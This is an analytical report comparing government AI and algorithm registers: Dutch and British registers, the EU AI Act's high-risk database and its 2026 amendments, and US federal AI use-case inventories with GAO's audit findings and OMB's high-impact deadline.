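The absence of drawbacks in the text suggests that filling in the form did not regularly lead officials to weigh them. This weakness dates back to at least 2023, when Compact quoted an entry for a licence-plate reader whose whole answer on proportionality was "No, this is an addition to manual enforcement."

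The auditors' second study weakens Van Marum's case against a legal duty. He had proposed the Algorithm Framework as part of the alternative, but six of the eight national bodies in the study had barely known of it beforehand, and staff who build and manage algorithms found it too complex. Only three of the eight could largely demonstrate that their algorithm complied with EU privacy law, and only two of the algorithms had measurable indicators that matched their purpose. The framework also focused on AI and was less useful for other algorithms, such as automated risk selection, which are the source of much of the Dutch concern.

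These results support only tentative conclusions. The auditors examined a few dozen entries out of well over a thousand, all from national bodies. Amsterdam does better on impact assessments, though about a third of the entries for its impactful algorithms list none. An organisation may have carried out an assessment and left the field blank, or discussed drawbacks in a meeting and left them out of the public text. The auditors also did not compare the same organisations before and after they began to register, which would be the proper test of the claim about internal control.

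The register seems to have helped Dutch organisations find their algorithms but to have done much less to make them examine them. One of the ten audited organisations assigned responsibility for each algorithm separately, while others assigned it only for the organisation as a whole. Assigning it separately takes more work, but it gives a particular person a reason to care whether an entry is right.

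The British procedure may do more for internal control, because several people handle a record before publication. A department that cannot explain its tool will probably notice in the process. ArcKit's drafting software could weaken this effect. A user types a command with the name of a tool and gets a draft record, which saves time but may produce a plausible answer to a question that nobody in the department had thought about.

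### No penalties

Neither country appears to have penalised an organisation for a missing entry, which is unsurprising. The Dutch government has no legal registration requirement to enforce. In Britain, a department that ignores the requirement breaks government policy, but Pi and colleagues found that there is no penalty for doing so.

Pressure therefore comes mainly from parliament. Dutch MPs have passed or proposed a series of motions, and ministries now report their progress in the central government's annual management report. In Britain, the Public Accounts Committee's criticism came before the promise to clear the backlog and probably helped bring it about. This pressure works best on ministries, whose leaders have to appear before MPs, and has little effect on a small municipality with an empty page in the register.

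A regulator could still punish the use of an unlisted algorithm under another law. If a Dutch municipality used an algorithm to process personal data unlawfully, the data protection authority could fine the municipality under privacy law, and the fine could be the same whether or not the algorithm was in the register.

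## The European Union's planned database of high-risk AI systems

The Dutch government has so far decided against a legal duty to register algorithms, but EU law will require some of them to be registered. Under the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, the European Commission must run a public database of high-risk AI systems, the category with the heaviest duties. Registration is one of those duties, and a provider that persistently ignores it can lose the right to sell its system. The rules for high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027, so no entry in the database can have led to enforcement yet.

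The European Union passed the AI Act in 2024 and revised it in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows the full Act with the changes marked.

### Who has to register

A system can be high-risk for either of two reasons. It may be part of a product, such as a lift or a medical device, that already has to pass an outside safety check. Or it may serve one of the purposes in Annex III of the Act, which fall into eight areas:

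- biometrics, such as face recognition and emotion recognition
- critical infrastructure
- education, including admissions and the monitoring of exams
- employment, from hiring to dismissal
- essential services, including welfare benefits, credit scores, life and health insurance, and emergency calls
- law enforcement
- migration, asylum and border control
- courts and elections

The database covers only the Annex III systems. Their providers must register themselves and the system before putting it on the market or into use. Public bodies, EU institutions and anyone acting on a public body's behalf must also register before they start using such a system. Other private deployers do not have to register, so a bank that buys a credit-scoring system will not appear in the database as its user.

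Systems for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control go into a section closed to the public. Only the Commission and the national authorities that supervise these systems can read it. Those authorities will be data protection authorities or similarly independent bodies. The exception depends on what the system does rather than who uses it, so if a police force bought software to select recruits, the entry would be public, because hiring is classed as employment.

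Registration is a condition of permission only for live face recognition by police in public places. A judge or an independent authority has to approve each use, and may do so only if the police have assessed the effects on fundamental rights and registered the system. In urgent cases the police may start using the system before registering it, but must then register it without undue delay. These entries will not be public either.

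Safety systems for road traffic, digital networks and supplies of water, gas, heating and electricity are listed in national registers instead of the EU database. The Act does not require countries to publish these registers, presumably because they could help an attacker. The Act does not cover military or national security systems.

The database will also cover fewer kinds of software than the Dutch register. To count as AI under the Act, a system must infer from its input how to produce a result. The Dutch health inspectorate's decision tree for new care providers follows fixed rules, so it probably would not qualify. The Dutch register may show some systems that are hidden in the EU database, since the justice and asylum ministries are supposed to publish some of their systems in the register.

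### What an entry will contain

Annex VIII has three lists of fields, and Article 49 shortens each of them for the closed section.

| Entry | Public version | What the closed section leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk system, by its provider | Names and contacts, trade name, purpose, a short description of its data and logic, status, any outside certificate, countries where it is available, declaration of conformity, instructions for use, an optional link | Data and logic, certificate, declaration, instructions, link |
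| System that its provider considers not high-risk | Names and contacts, trade name, purpose, the exemption claimed, status | The exemption claimed |
| Use of a high-risk system by a public body | Names and contacts, a link to the provider's entry, summaries of the assessments of fundamental rights and, where applicable, data protection | Both summaries |

A data protection official will therefore find less about a police system in the closed section than anyone can find about a hiring tool in the public one. The official can ask for more information, but if a police force or border agency built the system itself, the technical documents stay on its premises, and only inspectors with the right security clearance may see them or a copy.

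The public entries could still be more useful than many in the Dutch register. Providers must by law keep them up to date, whereas Amsterdam's entry for Smart Check still contains claims that the city's own pilot undermined. Providers must also upload the instructions for use, which may be franker than a description for the public because customers depend on them to operate the system. A system's status can be listed as "recalled", so the database should show when a provider has had to take back a product. The database has no fields for error rates, bias test results or the number of complaints.

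No one has to approve an entry before it appears in the database. Article 71 makes the Commission responsible for running the database and supporting its users, but not for checking their entries. Outside certificates will be rare because biometric systems are currently the only ones in Annex III that may need an independent assessor. For other systems, readers have only the declaration of conformity, the provider's own statement that its system meets the Act's requirements. China's filing process for generative AI services is stricter at this stage because officials test a chatbot before accepting its filing.

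### One hiring tool, two employers

Suppose a software firm in Lyon sells a supermarket chain and a labour ministry a tool that scores job applicants. Annex III includes tools that filter applications or evaluate candidates, so the firm has to register the tool before selling it. The table shows what a rejected applicant could then look up.

| What the applicant wants to know | Supermarket | Ministry |
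|---|---|---|
| Does such a tool exist, and what is it for? | Yes, from the firm's entry | Yes, from the firm's entry |
| What data does it use, and how does it work? | A short description | A short description |
| Does this employer use it? | No entry | Yes |
| Whom can I contact at the employer? | No entry | The person who submitted the entry |
| What risks to applicants did the employer find? | No entry | Summaries of the impact assessments |
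| How often is it wrong? | No field for this | No field for this |

The supermarket may well reject far more people than the ministry, but an applicant could find out that it uses the tool only from the supermarket or someone who works there. Article 86 would then entitle her to an explanation of the tool's role in the decision. That right applies to both employers, so the gap in the database matters most to people who do not know that software was involved.

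If the ministry had built the tool itself, it would be both provider and deployer and would have to fill in the form for each. Amsterdam would probably have been in this position with Smart Check, since the annex covers systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for benefits.

### When a provider decides that its system is not high-risk

Not every system in the eight areas is high-risk. Under Article 6(3), a system escapes the category if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights and meets at least one of four conditions:

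- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of something a person has already done.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing a person's assessment unless someone properly reviews the result.
- It does preparatory work for an assessment.

A system that profiles people (roughly, uses personal data to evaluate them) is always high-risk. Software that converts CVs into a common layout could qualify for the exemption, but the Lyon firm's tool could not because it scores applicants.

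The provider itself decides whether its system is high-risk. If it decides the system is not, it has to document its reasoning before the system goes on the market and show it to the authorities if they ask. The 2024 Act also required the provider to register the system in the database, with a short summary of why it was not high-risk. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed dropping this registration duty as part of the Digital Omnibus. It presented the change as a way to reduce the burden on providers, according to the proposal's text on IPEX, a website where parliaments in the EU exchange documents.

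The proposal had some logic, since an entry for a system that really poses no significant risk mostly adds clutter. Authorities could also still ask for the provider's reasoning, but only if they had heard of the system. Without registration, a provider could put its product in the lower category and no regulator would know there was a decision to check.

The EU's two data protection bodies delivered a joint opinion on the whole proposal on 20 January 2026. Three weeks later, 60 civil society organisations, independent public authorities and individuals signed a letter asking lawmakers to keep the duty to register. One signatory was EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. Its statement *AI Omnibus* (2026) warned that the Act could turn into self-regulation, in which the public has to trust the developers of potentially harmful systems. It also cited the Commission's own estimate that a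 company would save about €100 by not registering.

That figure is too low to make the burden a convincing reason for dropping the duty. It also suggests that the entries would contain little. Compact expected the work behind a register entry in the Netherlands to take several days per algorithm, while €100 pays for perhaps an hour or two. The comparison is a little unfair because a provider has to write its full assessment anyway and only copies the main points into the database.

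Parliament adopted its amendments in March 2026 and agreed the final text with the member states' governments in June. They kept the duty to register these systems, and in the preamble to the amending law they called registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability". The law deleted two of the nine fields: the short summary of the provider's grounds and the list of countries where the system is available. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), a law firm's summary, confirms that the duty remains and that providers have less information to supply.

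The opponents of the Commission's proposal won the main point, but both deletions will make the entries harder to use. A provider still has to name the condition it relies on, such as "narrow procedural task", but no longer has to explain publicly why it fits. Readers can notice when the condition conflicts with the stated purpose, but a vague purpose will hide most mistakes. The list of countries would have mattered most to regulators, because they work country by country. An official in Lisbon who wants to check the hiring tools on sale in Portugal will now have to ask each provider whether it sells there.

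The provider's decision can also affect what public bodies disclose, because they must register only their use of high-risk systems. If the Lyon firm wrongly registered its tool as not high-risk, the ministry would still have to list its use, since the duty depends on what the tool does, not the firm's label. But a ministry that relied on the label might not realise this, and an applicant would then know as little about the ministry's use of the tool as about the supermarket's.

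Providers have good reason to choose the lower category because it spares them most of the Act's requirements. Irrgang of the Netherlands Court of Audit described the same incentive in Dutch government bodies that rate their own systems, and US agencies can also decide that a system they use is not high-impact. Clear guidance would at least reduce honest mistakes. The Commission was due to publish guidelines with practical examples by 2 February 2026, but Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that they were still a draft when the amending law came out in July.

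### How an entry could start a case

Each EU country has to appoint at least one market surveillance authority, an office that checks whether products on sale comply with the law. Article 80 allows these authorities to check providers' classifications and specifically mentions the database as a source for doing so. No rule for the Dutch or British registers gives a regulator a comparable role. Suppose the Lyon firm has registered its scoring tool as a narrow procedural task. A case could then proceed as follows:

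1. An official looks through the employment entries and notices that a tool for "ranking applicants" claims to be procedural.
2. The authority asks the firm for its written assessment.
3. It evaluates the tool against the conditions in Article 6(3) and the Commission's guidelines, and finds that the tool profiles people and is therefore high-risk.
4. It orders the firm to meet the requirements for high-risk systems by a deadline.
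5. If the firm misses the deadline, it faces a fine, and the authority can restrict the tool, ban it from the national market or have it recalled.

A firm that chose the wrong category to avoid the requirements faces a fine even if it then corrects the problem. The authority would have to show that the firm meant to avoid them, which may be difficult when the database contains only the name of a condition. The firm's internal assessment is likely to be better evidence of its intent.

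Once a tool counts as high-risk, the authority can demand full access to its documentation and to the data used to train and test it. It can also see the source code if other checks have proved insufficient. This is far more information than the database holds, and inspectors would mainly use the database to decide which tools to examine.

Breaches of a provider's main duties carry fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The €15 million figure is more than a thousand times the top fine in China for failing to file a recommendation algorithm. For small and medium-sized firms, and slightly larger ones known as small mid-caps, the limit is the lower of the two amounts. If the Lyon firm had a turnover of €10 million, it could be fined at most €300,000.

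Under Article 83, an authority that finds an unregistered system first orders the provider to register it. If the provider does not, the authority must restrict or ban the sale of the high-risk system, or have it withdrawn or recalled. The article is less clear about systems that really are not high-risk, because the power to ban mentions only high-risk ones. An authority could therefore order a provider that skips the short registration form to complete it, but any further penalty may depend on national law.

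Each EU country decides how far its authorities can fine public bodies, so a ministry that hides its use of an AI hiring tool might face a large fine in one country and none in another. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, can fine them up to €750,000 for most breaches.

With a few exceptions, the Commission's AI Office has sole responsibility for systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also developed the underlying general-purpose model. The office, rather than a national authority, would therefore handle a hiring tool that a large AI company built on its own model. The office must publish its decisions on breaches and on binding commitments, including the names of the parties and any penalties. Outsiders should then be able to trace a case from a database entry to its outcome, which they cannot do in China. National authorities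 must report their fines to the Commission every year.

Investigations may start more often from complaints than from database entries, as they seem to at the Dutch data protection authority. Anyone with grounds to believe that a company or public body has broken the Act can complain to a market surveillance authority. Equality bodies and other bodies that protect fundamental rights can also obtain documents through that authority and ask it to organise a test of the system if the documents are not enough. In such cases, an entry would mainly help to identify the provider and show what it had claimed.

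All of this requires authorities with enough staff to read the entries. Article 80 permits checks of the database but does not require any. Countries were also late in setting up their authorities, one of the reasons lawmakers gave for postponing the rules.

### The delay and the older systems

The other main reason for the delay was that technical standards, which tell providers in detail how to comply, were not ready. The amending law moved the dates as follows.

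| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III purposes, such as hiring, credit and policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products such as lifts and medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The 2027 date is the one that matters for the database, because AI in products does not have to be registered there. The postponement does not mention Article 49, so on a literal reading the duty to register has applied since 2 August 2026. That duty has no practical effect yet, because the article that determines which systems are high-risk applies only from the new dates.

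It is unclear how much of the database the Commission has built. Article 71 requires it to consult experts on the specifications and to make the public part easy to search and machine-readable, but does not itself set an opening date. The Commission has about a year left before providers must start registering.

Even then, many systems already in use will be missing from the database. The Act will apply to high-risk systems that were on the market before the new date only if their design later changes significantly. One lawful sale before that date exempts a whole product line. If the Lyon firm sold its first copy in November 2027, it could keep selling that version to supermarkets for years without registering it. This gives firms a reason to launch early, but they update AI products so often that many will probably lose the exemption soon.

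Systems intended for public authorities have a shorter exemption. Their providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed, so a ministry that was already using the hiring tool in 2027 might not appear in the database until almost three years after it opens to new systems.

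## What the US federal AI inventories list and leave out

US federal agencies have been publishing lists of their own AI uses for several years, while companies do not have to register anything in the EU's database until December 2027. For 2025, the agencies reported 3,611 use cases, about two and a half times the number of entries in the Dutch register. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, has examined these inventories several times and found many faulty entries and some important tools missing, including tools that contractors supply.

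### From an executive order to a yearly list

On 3 December 2020, President Trump signed the executive order that created the inventories. Two years later Congress also required them by statute, in the Advancing American AI Act. President Biden added reporting duties with an order in October 2023, which Trump revoked in January 2025. The inventories continued because the 2020 order and the Act were still in force. The Act requires reporting only through 2027, according to GAO's May 2026 report *AI in Small Business Contracting*. Unless Congress extends the requirement, a later president could then end the inventories by withdrawing the 2020 order and some guidance.

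The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the president's budget office, tells agencies what to list. The first form, from 2021, covered little more than a name, a contact, a summary, the stage of development and whether the public could see the entry. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) has 23 fields for any use case and nine more for deployed "high-impact" ones, the category that needs extra safeguards. In one field, agencies list the demographic variables a model uses, such as age or sex, but no field covers error rates or complaints.

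Agencies have to list AI at every stage, from development to retirement, including AI that an outside company built or bought for them. If they are unsure whether something belongs, they should include it. OMB checks their submissions against the required fields, but its guidance sets no penalty for a late, false or missing inventory.

Compliance with federal AI rules was poor at first and then improved. *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* (Wang, Suzgun and colleagues, 2025) compares two sets of plans that agencies had to publish. Only 5 of 40 agencies published the plan required by a 2019 order, but by late October 2024, 30 of 35 large agencies had published the plan due that September. OMB had told agencies to post their inventories at a consistent web address, which makes them much easier to find.

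A plan is easier to publish than an accurate inventory, though, because an agency can write a plan without finding out what AI every office is using. Wang and colleagues also found that 89% of the chief AI officers agencies had named already held another significant post, so they have to divide their time between AI and other duties.

### What agencies may leave out

The inventories have several large gaps, most of which the rules allow.

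| Missing from the individual entries | What the 2025 guidance says | What the public can still see |
|---|---|---|
| Department of Defense and intelligence agencies | Exempt | Nothing |
| National security systems at other agencies | Exempt | Nothing |
| Basic and applied research | Exempt, with three exceptions | Only the exceptions |
| Sensitive uses | Agencies report them to OMB but may withhold them from the public | Nothing, or an entry with gaps |
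| Common commercial tools | Agencies may report 20 kinds of use collectively | One line for each kind |
| AI deployed through DOGE | No specific exemption | Nothing |

The defence exemption covers some of the most serious uses of AI. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), a think tank's study of the inventories, cites Wall Street Journal reports that the Department of Defense used Anthropic's Claude model in the operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Such a use would not appear in an inventory. According to FedScoop's *Federal government discloses more than 1,700 AI use cases* (2024), the Biden administration told agencies in 2024 to publish at least summary figures on uses they did not list individually, but it was unclear when those figures would appear. The 2025 guidance does not require such figures.

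The written rules on withholding sensitive uses are fairly strict. An agency may withhold an entry only if publishing it would conflict with the law or government-wide policy. If only some details are sensitive, the agency must publish the rest. It may not withhold an entry to avoid embarrassment or to conceal inefficiency or lawbreaking.

For fiscal 2022, large civilian agencies reported 1,241 AI use cases to OMB and cleared 888 for publication, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The Department of Energy cleared none of its 117, and the State Department cleared 10 of its 71. Some of the omissions may have been careless, because GAO counted a use as undisclosed if the agency had not answered whether it could be published.

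The rule on commercial tools is mostly sensible. An agency can report each kind of use once, unless the use is high-impact. If staff throughout an agency use Microsoft's Copilot to draft letters and summarise meetings, readers would learn very little from hundreds of separate entries. The US International Trade Commission found only uses of this kind to report. Its *2025 Inventory of AI Use Cases* (2026) is a short table with the kind of use, the product and a rough number of users, such as "1-100".

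But under the same rule, some of the most widespread AI in government takes up only a few lines. An OMB official said in spring 2026 that more than three quarters of the largest agencies had given at least 10,000 employees a major chatbot, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. A reader cannot tell from a line about "first drafts" whether staff are drafting invitations or letters denying benefits.

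Brookings found that the 2025 inventories do not account for AI deployed through the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's drive to cut costs across the government, partly with new technology. The reason is unclear, since the guidance does not name DOGE among the exemptions. This gap is more worrying than the one for office software because DOGE's work affected federal jobs and contracts across many agencies.

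### Growth of 70% or 105%

News reports gave two very different figures for growth in 2025 because they started from different totals for 2024.

| Inventory | Use cases | What the total covers |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2022 | 1,241 | Public and undisclosed uses at 20 large civilian agencies |
| 2023 | 710 | Public uses |
| 2024, on 17 December | 1,757 | Public uses at the 37 agencies that had submitted by then |
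| 2024, later total | 2,133 | Public uses at 41 agencies |
| 2025 | 3,611 | Public uses |

Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* compares 3,611 use cases in 2025 with 1,757 in 2024, which gives growth of about 105%. The 2024 total comes from OMB's *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* (2024), a web page with figures from the day after the agencies' deadline, when the Department of Justice was not yet included. OMB then added late submissions, which raised the total by 376 to 2,133.

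The Justice Department probably accounts for about 240 of those 2024 entries. It listed 315 for 2025, nearly 31% more than the year before, according to MeriTalk's *DOJ Says AI Use Cases Grew Nearly 31% in 2025*.

Brookings and FedScoop compare 3,611 with the later total of 2,133 and report growth of about 70%. This is the better figure because both totals include late submissions. Public use cases roughly tripled from 2023 to 2024, but using the early total gives a rise of only about two and a half times. CDO Magazine's *Federal Agencies Report 3600+ AI Use Cases as Adoption Accelerates* (2026) starts from 2,133 but still describes the new total as more than double.

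Sources also disagree about the number of agencies. Government Executive counts 56 that submitted an inventory for 2025, and Brookings counts 41 that documented individual use cases. Like the Trade Commission, the other 15 probably had only common commercial tools to report or no AI at all.

The total of 3,611 also includes use cases that were not in operation. Agencies had deployed or were piloting 1,818 of them, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026), and had retired about 9%. Roughly 40% were therefore still in development.

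### NASA's missing and returning research

NASA reported 390 use cases in fiscal 2022, more than any other agency GAO examined. It reported 18 for 2024 and 425 for 2025. A NASA spokeswoman, Jennifer Dooren, told FedScoop that the latest rise did not reflect a major change in strategy or actual use. The agency had included research and development that it had not reported before, partly because the reporting requirements had changed.

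A comparison of OMB's texts suggests that the change that mattered was the broader requirement to list research. In 2024, agencies had to list research only if it already influenced decisions about individuals or if the agency had approved its move into normal operation. The 2025 guidance added research meant to develop a particular AI application for the agency's own use. NASA says that most of its AI is still in research because of the strict safety standards for human spaceflight, so this addition could easily bring in hundreds of entries.

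The high count for fiscal 2022 had a similar cause. Agencies were supposed to leave out research that year, but GAO found 277 research entries at nine agencies, including NASA. Even if all 277 had been NASA's, removing them would have left NASA with 113 entries. Wrongly listed research therefore cannot explain the whole drop to 18 unless GAO caught only the obvious cases.

NASA's 407 additional entries make up more than a quarter of the government's growth in 2025. Without NASA, the increase falls from 69% to about 51%. The Department of Energy's count rose 330%, to 340 entries. The department had attributed an earlier jump to a clarification of what counts as research. Without either agency, the government's increase is about 40%.

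Other rules can also change the count. In 2023 agencies had to list every regression model, a common statistical method, however simple, but in 2024 they did not. Reporting office tools collectively keeps the total down. Government use of AI almost certainly grew in 2025, but the inventories are a poor guide to how fast.

### Faulty entries

For its 2023 report, GAO compared the inventories of 23 large civilian agencies with the official instructions. Twenty agencies had reported use cases, and only five of these had supplied complete information for every one. GAO found several kinds of fault at the other 15:

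- Thirteen agencies left out required items, such as the office responsible or a contact.
- Nine invented their own answers for the stage of development. Veterans Affairs entered "FDA approved" for some uses because none of the official options seemed to fit.
- Nine listed research that they should have left out.
- Four listed some use cases twice.
- Two listed software that they later decided was not AI, including 15 entries at the State Department.

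The most important omission for an outside reader is the stage of a use case. Agencies did not give one for 346 of the 1,241 use cases, so nobody could tell from the list whether those systems were running or only ideas.

This audit tested how well agencies had filled in the form, not whether they had listed every use case, so an agency could do well by describing a few tools carefully even if it overlooked the rest. The Department of Justice was one of the five agencies with complete information, but it had listed only four use cases. Some of the growth to 315 is surely new AI, but a department that includes the FBI was almost certainly using AI for more than four tasks in 2022.

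GAO recommended that all 15 agencies correct their inventories. Progress was slow. For example, the Department of Homeland Security submitted its 2023 inventory as evidence of improvement, but GAO found that it still had gaps.

GAO had also looked more closely at that department's only two cybersecurity entries. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports that one was not AI. Officials reviewed entries before adding them but did not check whether the software was AI. Two entries are too few to estimate an error rate, but without that check, there could have been mistakes anywhere in the department's list. In October 2024 the department made an inventory manager in each of its branches responsible for accuracy, with a second review at headquarters.

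### An agency that published nothing

The Small Business Administration incorrectly told GAO for the 2023 report that it had no AI use cases. In 2021 it had adopted a machine-learning model to prevent fraud in its pandemic loan programmes. Officials later told GAO that they had not asked about AI outside the office of the chief information officer.

In 2024 the SBA asked for AI use cases and drew up an internal list of 21. It promised on its website to publish an inventory by December, but did not. Officials could not explain why or say whether OMB had received the list, because the staff responsible had left and nobody had documented the decisions. Weeks before the missed deadline, all 24 of the largest agencies, including the SBA, had published their plans for complying with the AI rules.

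The SBA published no AI inventory while it was using AI on loans. It paused all its AI in March 2025 and published its first inventory on 12 March 2026, about six weeks late. That inventory listed seven use cases, all still in early development and without end users. The fraud model was never in a public inventory.

The consequences came from Congress and auditors, and none was a penalty. GAO recommended written procedures, and the SBA agreed. FedScoop reported that the House Small Business Committee unanimously approved a bill that would require the agency to report to Congress on its AI every year. Another bill, the *Small Business Administration Artificial Intelligence Adoption Reporting Act of 2026*, would order the agency to carry out GAO's recommendation. In September 2026, the agency's inspector general called for an AI governance board and better classification of high-impact uses,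 according to *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (Bracken, 2026).

### The tax agency's internal list

GAO's most thorough audit of a single inventory concerns the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency. The auditors worked from April 2024 to March 2026 and had access to both the internal and public inventories. They tested the entries for completeness and consistency, then used documents and interviews to look for unlisted AI.

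GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that in December 2024 the IRS had 107 AI use cases on its internal list and 49 in the public inventory. The rules let the agency withhold sensitive uses and some research, so the gap is not itself evidence of wrongdoing, but it shows how little the public inventory can reveal about an agency with great power over individuals. By June 2025 the internal list had grown to 126 use cases, 65 of which the IRS had marked as sensitive or as research exempt from publication.

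Of the IRS's 126 internal entries, 62 had at least one fault. More than a quarter omitted the expected benefit, nearly 10% lacked a status or stage of development, and at least 10% did not name all the offices involved.

Some entries also combined uses that GAO thought should be listed separately. The IRS had built a tool to choose tax returns for research audits, and two other units later used it to choose taxpayers for risk-based audits. The IRS listed all three uses in one entry, which its officials defended because the uses had similar goals. GAO had the better argument, because a tool can work well on one group of taxpayers and badly on another, and each use may need its own decision about safeguards.

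New tools could take a long time to reach the list. The IRS had started 43 of its use cases before its first public inventory in August 2022, but did not add them to its internal list until 2023 or later. Work on software that looks for possible insider threats among users of IRS systems began in November 2022, but the software was not listed until June 2025.

The team that oversees AI at the IRS lost more than three quarters of its staff in 2025 and suspended its reviews of inventory entries as a result. Officials told GAO that they would rather accept a partial entry than have none. This is a reasonable choice for oversight, because an auditor can ask about a tool listed with only a name and a contact but is unlikely to ask about an unlisted one.

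### Why contracted AI goes unlisted

The missing tools were a more serious problem than the blank fields. The internal list left out the AI that ID.me, an IRS contractor, uses to verify taxpayers' identities, partly with biometric technology. It also left out several tools from contractors that the agency's criminal investigators use to gather information online and build cases.

GAO's interviews point to several causes:

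- **Officials did not know that the service contained AI.** This was the explanation they gave for ID.me. A contract usually specifies the result the agency wants, such as a verified identity, and leaves the technology to the supplier.
- **Officials did not know that the duty applied.** IRS policy covered all AI, but neither the policy nor the requests for new entries mentioned contracted tools. Staff responsible for missing tools had heard of the rules and thought they applied to other people's systems.
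- **Nobody had reviewed all the contracts.** Officials had run some keyword searches, but the IRS still had thousands of contract documents that it had not examined for AI, and had no process for spotting AI in new ones.
- **Investigators were worried about secrecy.** They said that they might have left tools out to avoid revealing information to people outside law enforcement. They also found OMB's 2024 instructions on commercial tools unclear.

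GAO suggested a fairly simple solution to the last concern, which was to put a general description on the main list and keep the details on a separate one. The investigators found the 2025 instructions clearer and planned to add seven use cases. Those seven and the two that the IRS began adding for ID.me are few compared with the 126 already listed. But GAO found only tools it had some reason to look for, so the true number of omissions could be much higher.

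Searching old contracts is harder because the documents may never use the word "AI", though an official who tried a keyword search still thought it feasible. The IRS owned contract software with an AI function for searching full texts, and had listed it in its own inventory, but in May 2025 had no plans to use it for this purpose. For new contracts, OMB has told agencies to require suppliers to disclose their use of AI "when appropriate", which leaves officials a lot of discretion and is less firm than Amsterdam's purchasing terms.

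The problem probably extends beyond the IRS. In 2021 GAO found that 20 federal agencies with law enforcement officers owned or used facial recognition systems, and it told 13 of them to start tracking which non-federal systems their staff used. Among the deployed AI use cases that agencies do list, Brookings found that contractors had helped build 72% of those for which agencies said who built the system, but most entries left this out. Dutch auditors found the same gap in Dutch national bodies.

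### What people have done with the lists

Despite these faults, the inventories have had more documented use than most registers. GAO compared the IRS's internal list with its public one. The internal list also helped GAO find duplicated work, including at least six tools, from different suppliers, that extracted data from paper tax forms. Staff in one unit had built a tool to analyse a tax form without knowing that another unit had a similar one. They said that checking the inventory earlier might have saved them the effort.

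GAO also used the inventories of 11 agencies to study generative AI and found that its use at those agencies grew about ninefold from 2023 to 2024.

Brookings combined three years of inventories with job advertisements and interviews with current and former federal technologists. Large agencies accounted for 76% of the use cases in 2025, up from 69% a year earlier, while the 11 small agencies that took part listed 60 in total. The gap partly reflects different missions, but small agencies may also lack the staff to develop AI or to report it.

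Brookings also found that some agencies listed ordinary statistical software as an AI use case, occasionally several times, and that offices sometimes gave the same tool different risk labels. OMB's combined lists for 2023 and 2024 left out the identification numbers that would let readers follow a system from year to year, so Brookings had to match entries by agency and name. It could match only a little over 1,000 of the 2,133 entries from 2024. For the rest, a reader cannot easily tell whether an agency renamed a system, stopped using it or dropped the entry. The 2025 guidance still lets agencies remove the identification numbers from their public lists.

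Journalists have used the lists to find out what particular agencies are doing. MeriTalk reported that about 62% of the Justice Department's deployed uses were in law enforcement. FedScoop found that a branch of the health department was using two AI tools to look for job descriptions and grants that conflicted with Trump's orders against diversity programmes. After the administration ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's software, Government Executive used the supplier field to count 25 uses of the company's Claude, mostly at the State and health departments. Few other registers would let a reader trace one supplier across a whole government.

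The Homeland Security review shows how an entry can lead to changes in a system. GAO set aside the cybersecurity entry, which was not AI, and assessed the other, a tool that detects personal information so that staff do not share it unnecessarily. The department had fully adopted only four of the 11 management practices GAO tested for. It had not documented where the tool's data came from or checked whether they were reliable.

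By January 2025 the department had done both, according to GAO. It had also begun tracking false detections and had set up regular monitoring. GAO can recommend changes but cannot order them, and the changes here mostly concerned how staff documented and supervised the tool. The tool posed less risk to the public than the contracted systems missing from the IRS list, which auditors could not have picked for review from an inventory.

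## The April 2026 deadline for high-impact AI in US agencies

A US agency faces no penalty for a careless inventory entry, but if it labels a use case "high-impact", it must put a set of safeguards in place, known as the minimum practices, or stop using the AI. This rule dates from April 2025, and agencies had until 3 April 2026 to comply. Some did, at least on paper. Others changed a label or a status so that the rule no longer applied. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which runs some of the government's most disputed systems, did not update its inventory until July.

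### What agencies had to do

The deadline comes from M-25-21, a memorandum by OMB's director, Russell Vought, that replaced the Biden administration's guidance on government AI. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025) gave agencies 365 days to document the minimum practices for every high-impact use. Agencies had to "safely discontinue" any use that did not comply. Neither the Dutch nor the British register has a rule like this.

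Suppose a benefits agency has a model that flags claims as possible fraud. To keep using it after the deadline, the agency has to do seven things:

- test the model in conditions close to real use, if necessary by sending it questions when the supplier keeps the code secret
- write an impact assessment covering the model's purpose, data, costs and possible effects on privacy and civil rights, which a colleague who did not help develop the model reviews and a named official signs
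- monitor the model for errors and unexpected effects
- train the staff who use it
- keep people in charge of it, with a fail-safe where practicable
- give claimants a prompt human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate
- let staff and the public send in comments, where appropriate

The qualifiers give an agency broad discretion, and the reviewer works for the same agency as the developers. The memorandum does not require the agency to publish its assessment, so the public mostly sees a line in the inventory showing whether the agency has completed each practice.

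Agencies also had ways to keep a system running without meeting every requirement.

| Route | Condition | Who decides | What the agency must publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiver | A practice would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or seriously obstruct critical operations | The agency's chief AI officer, who must reconfirm it every year and report it to OMB | A summary with the reason |
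| Pilot | The trial is limited in scale and duration, and people can opt out when possible | The chief AI officer | No separate summary |
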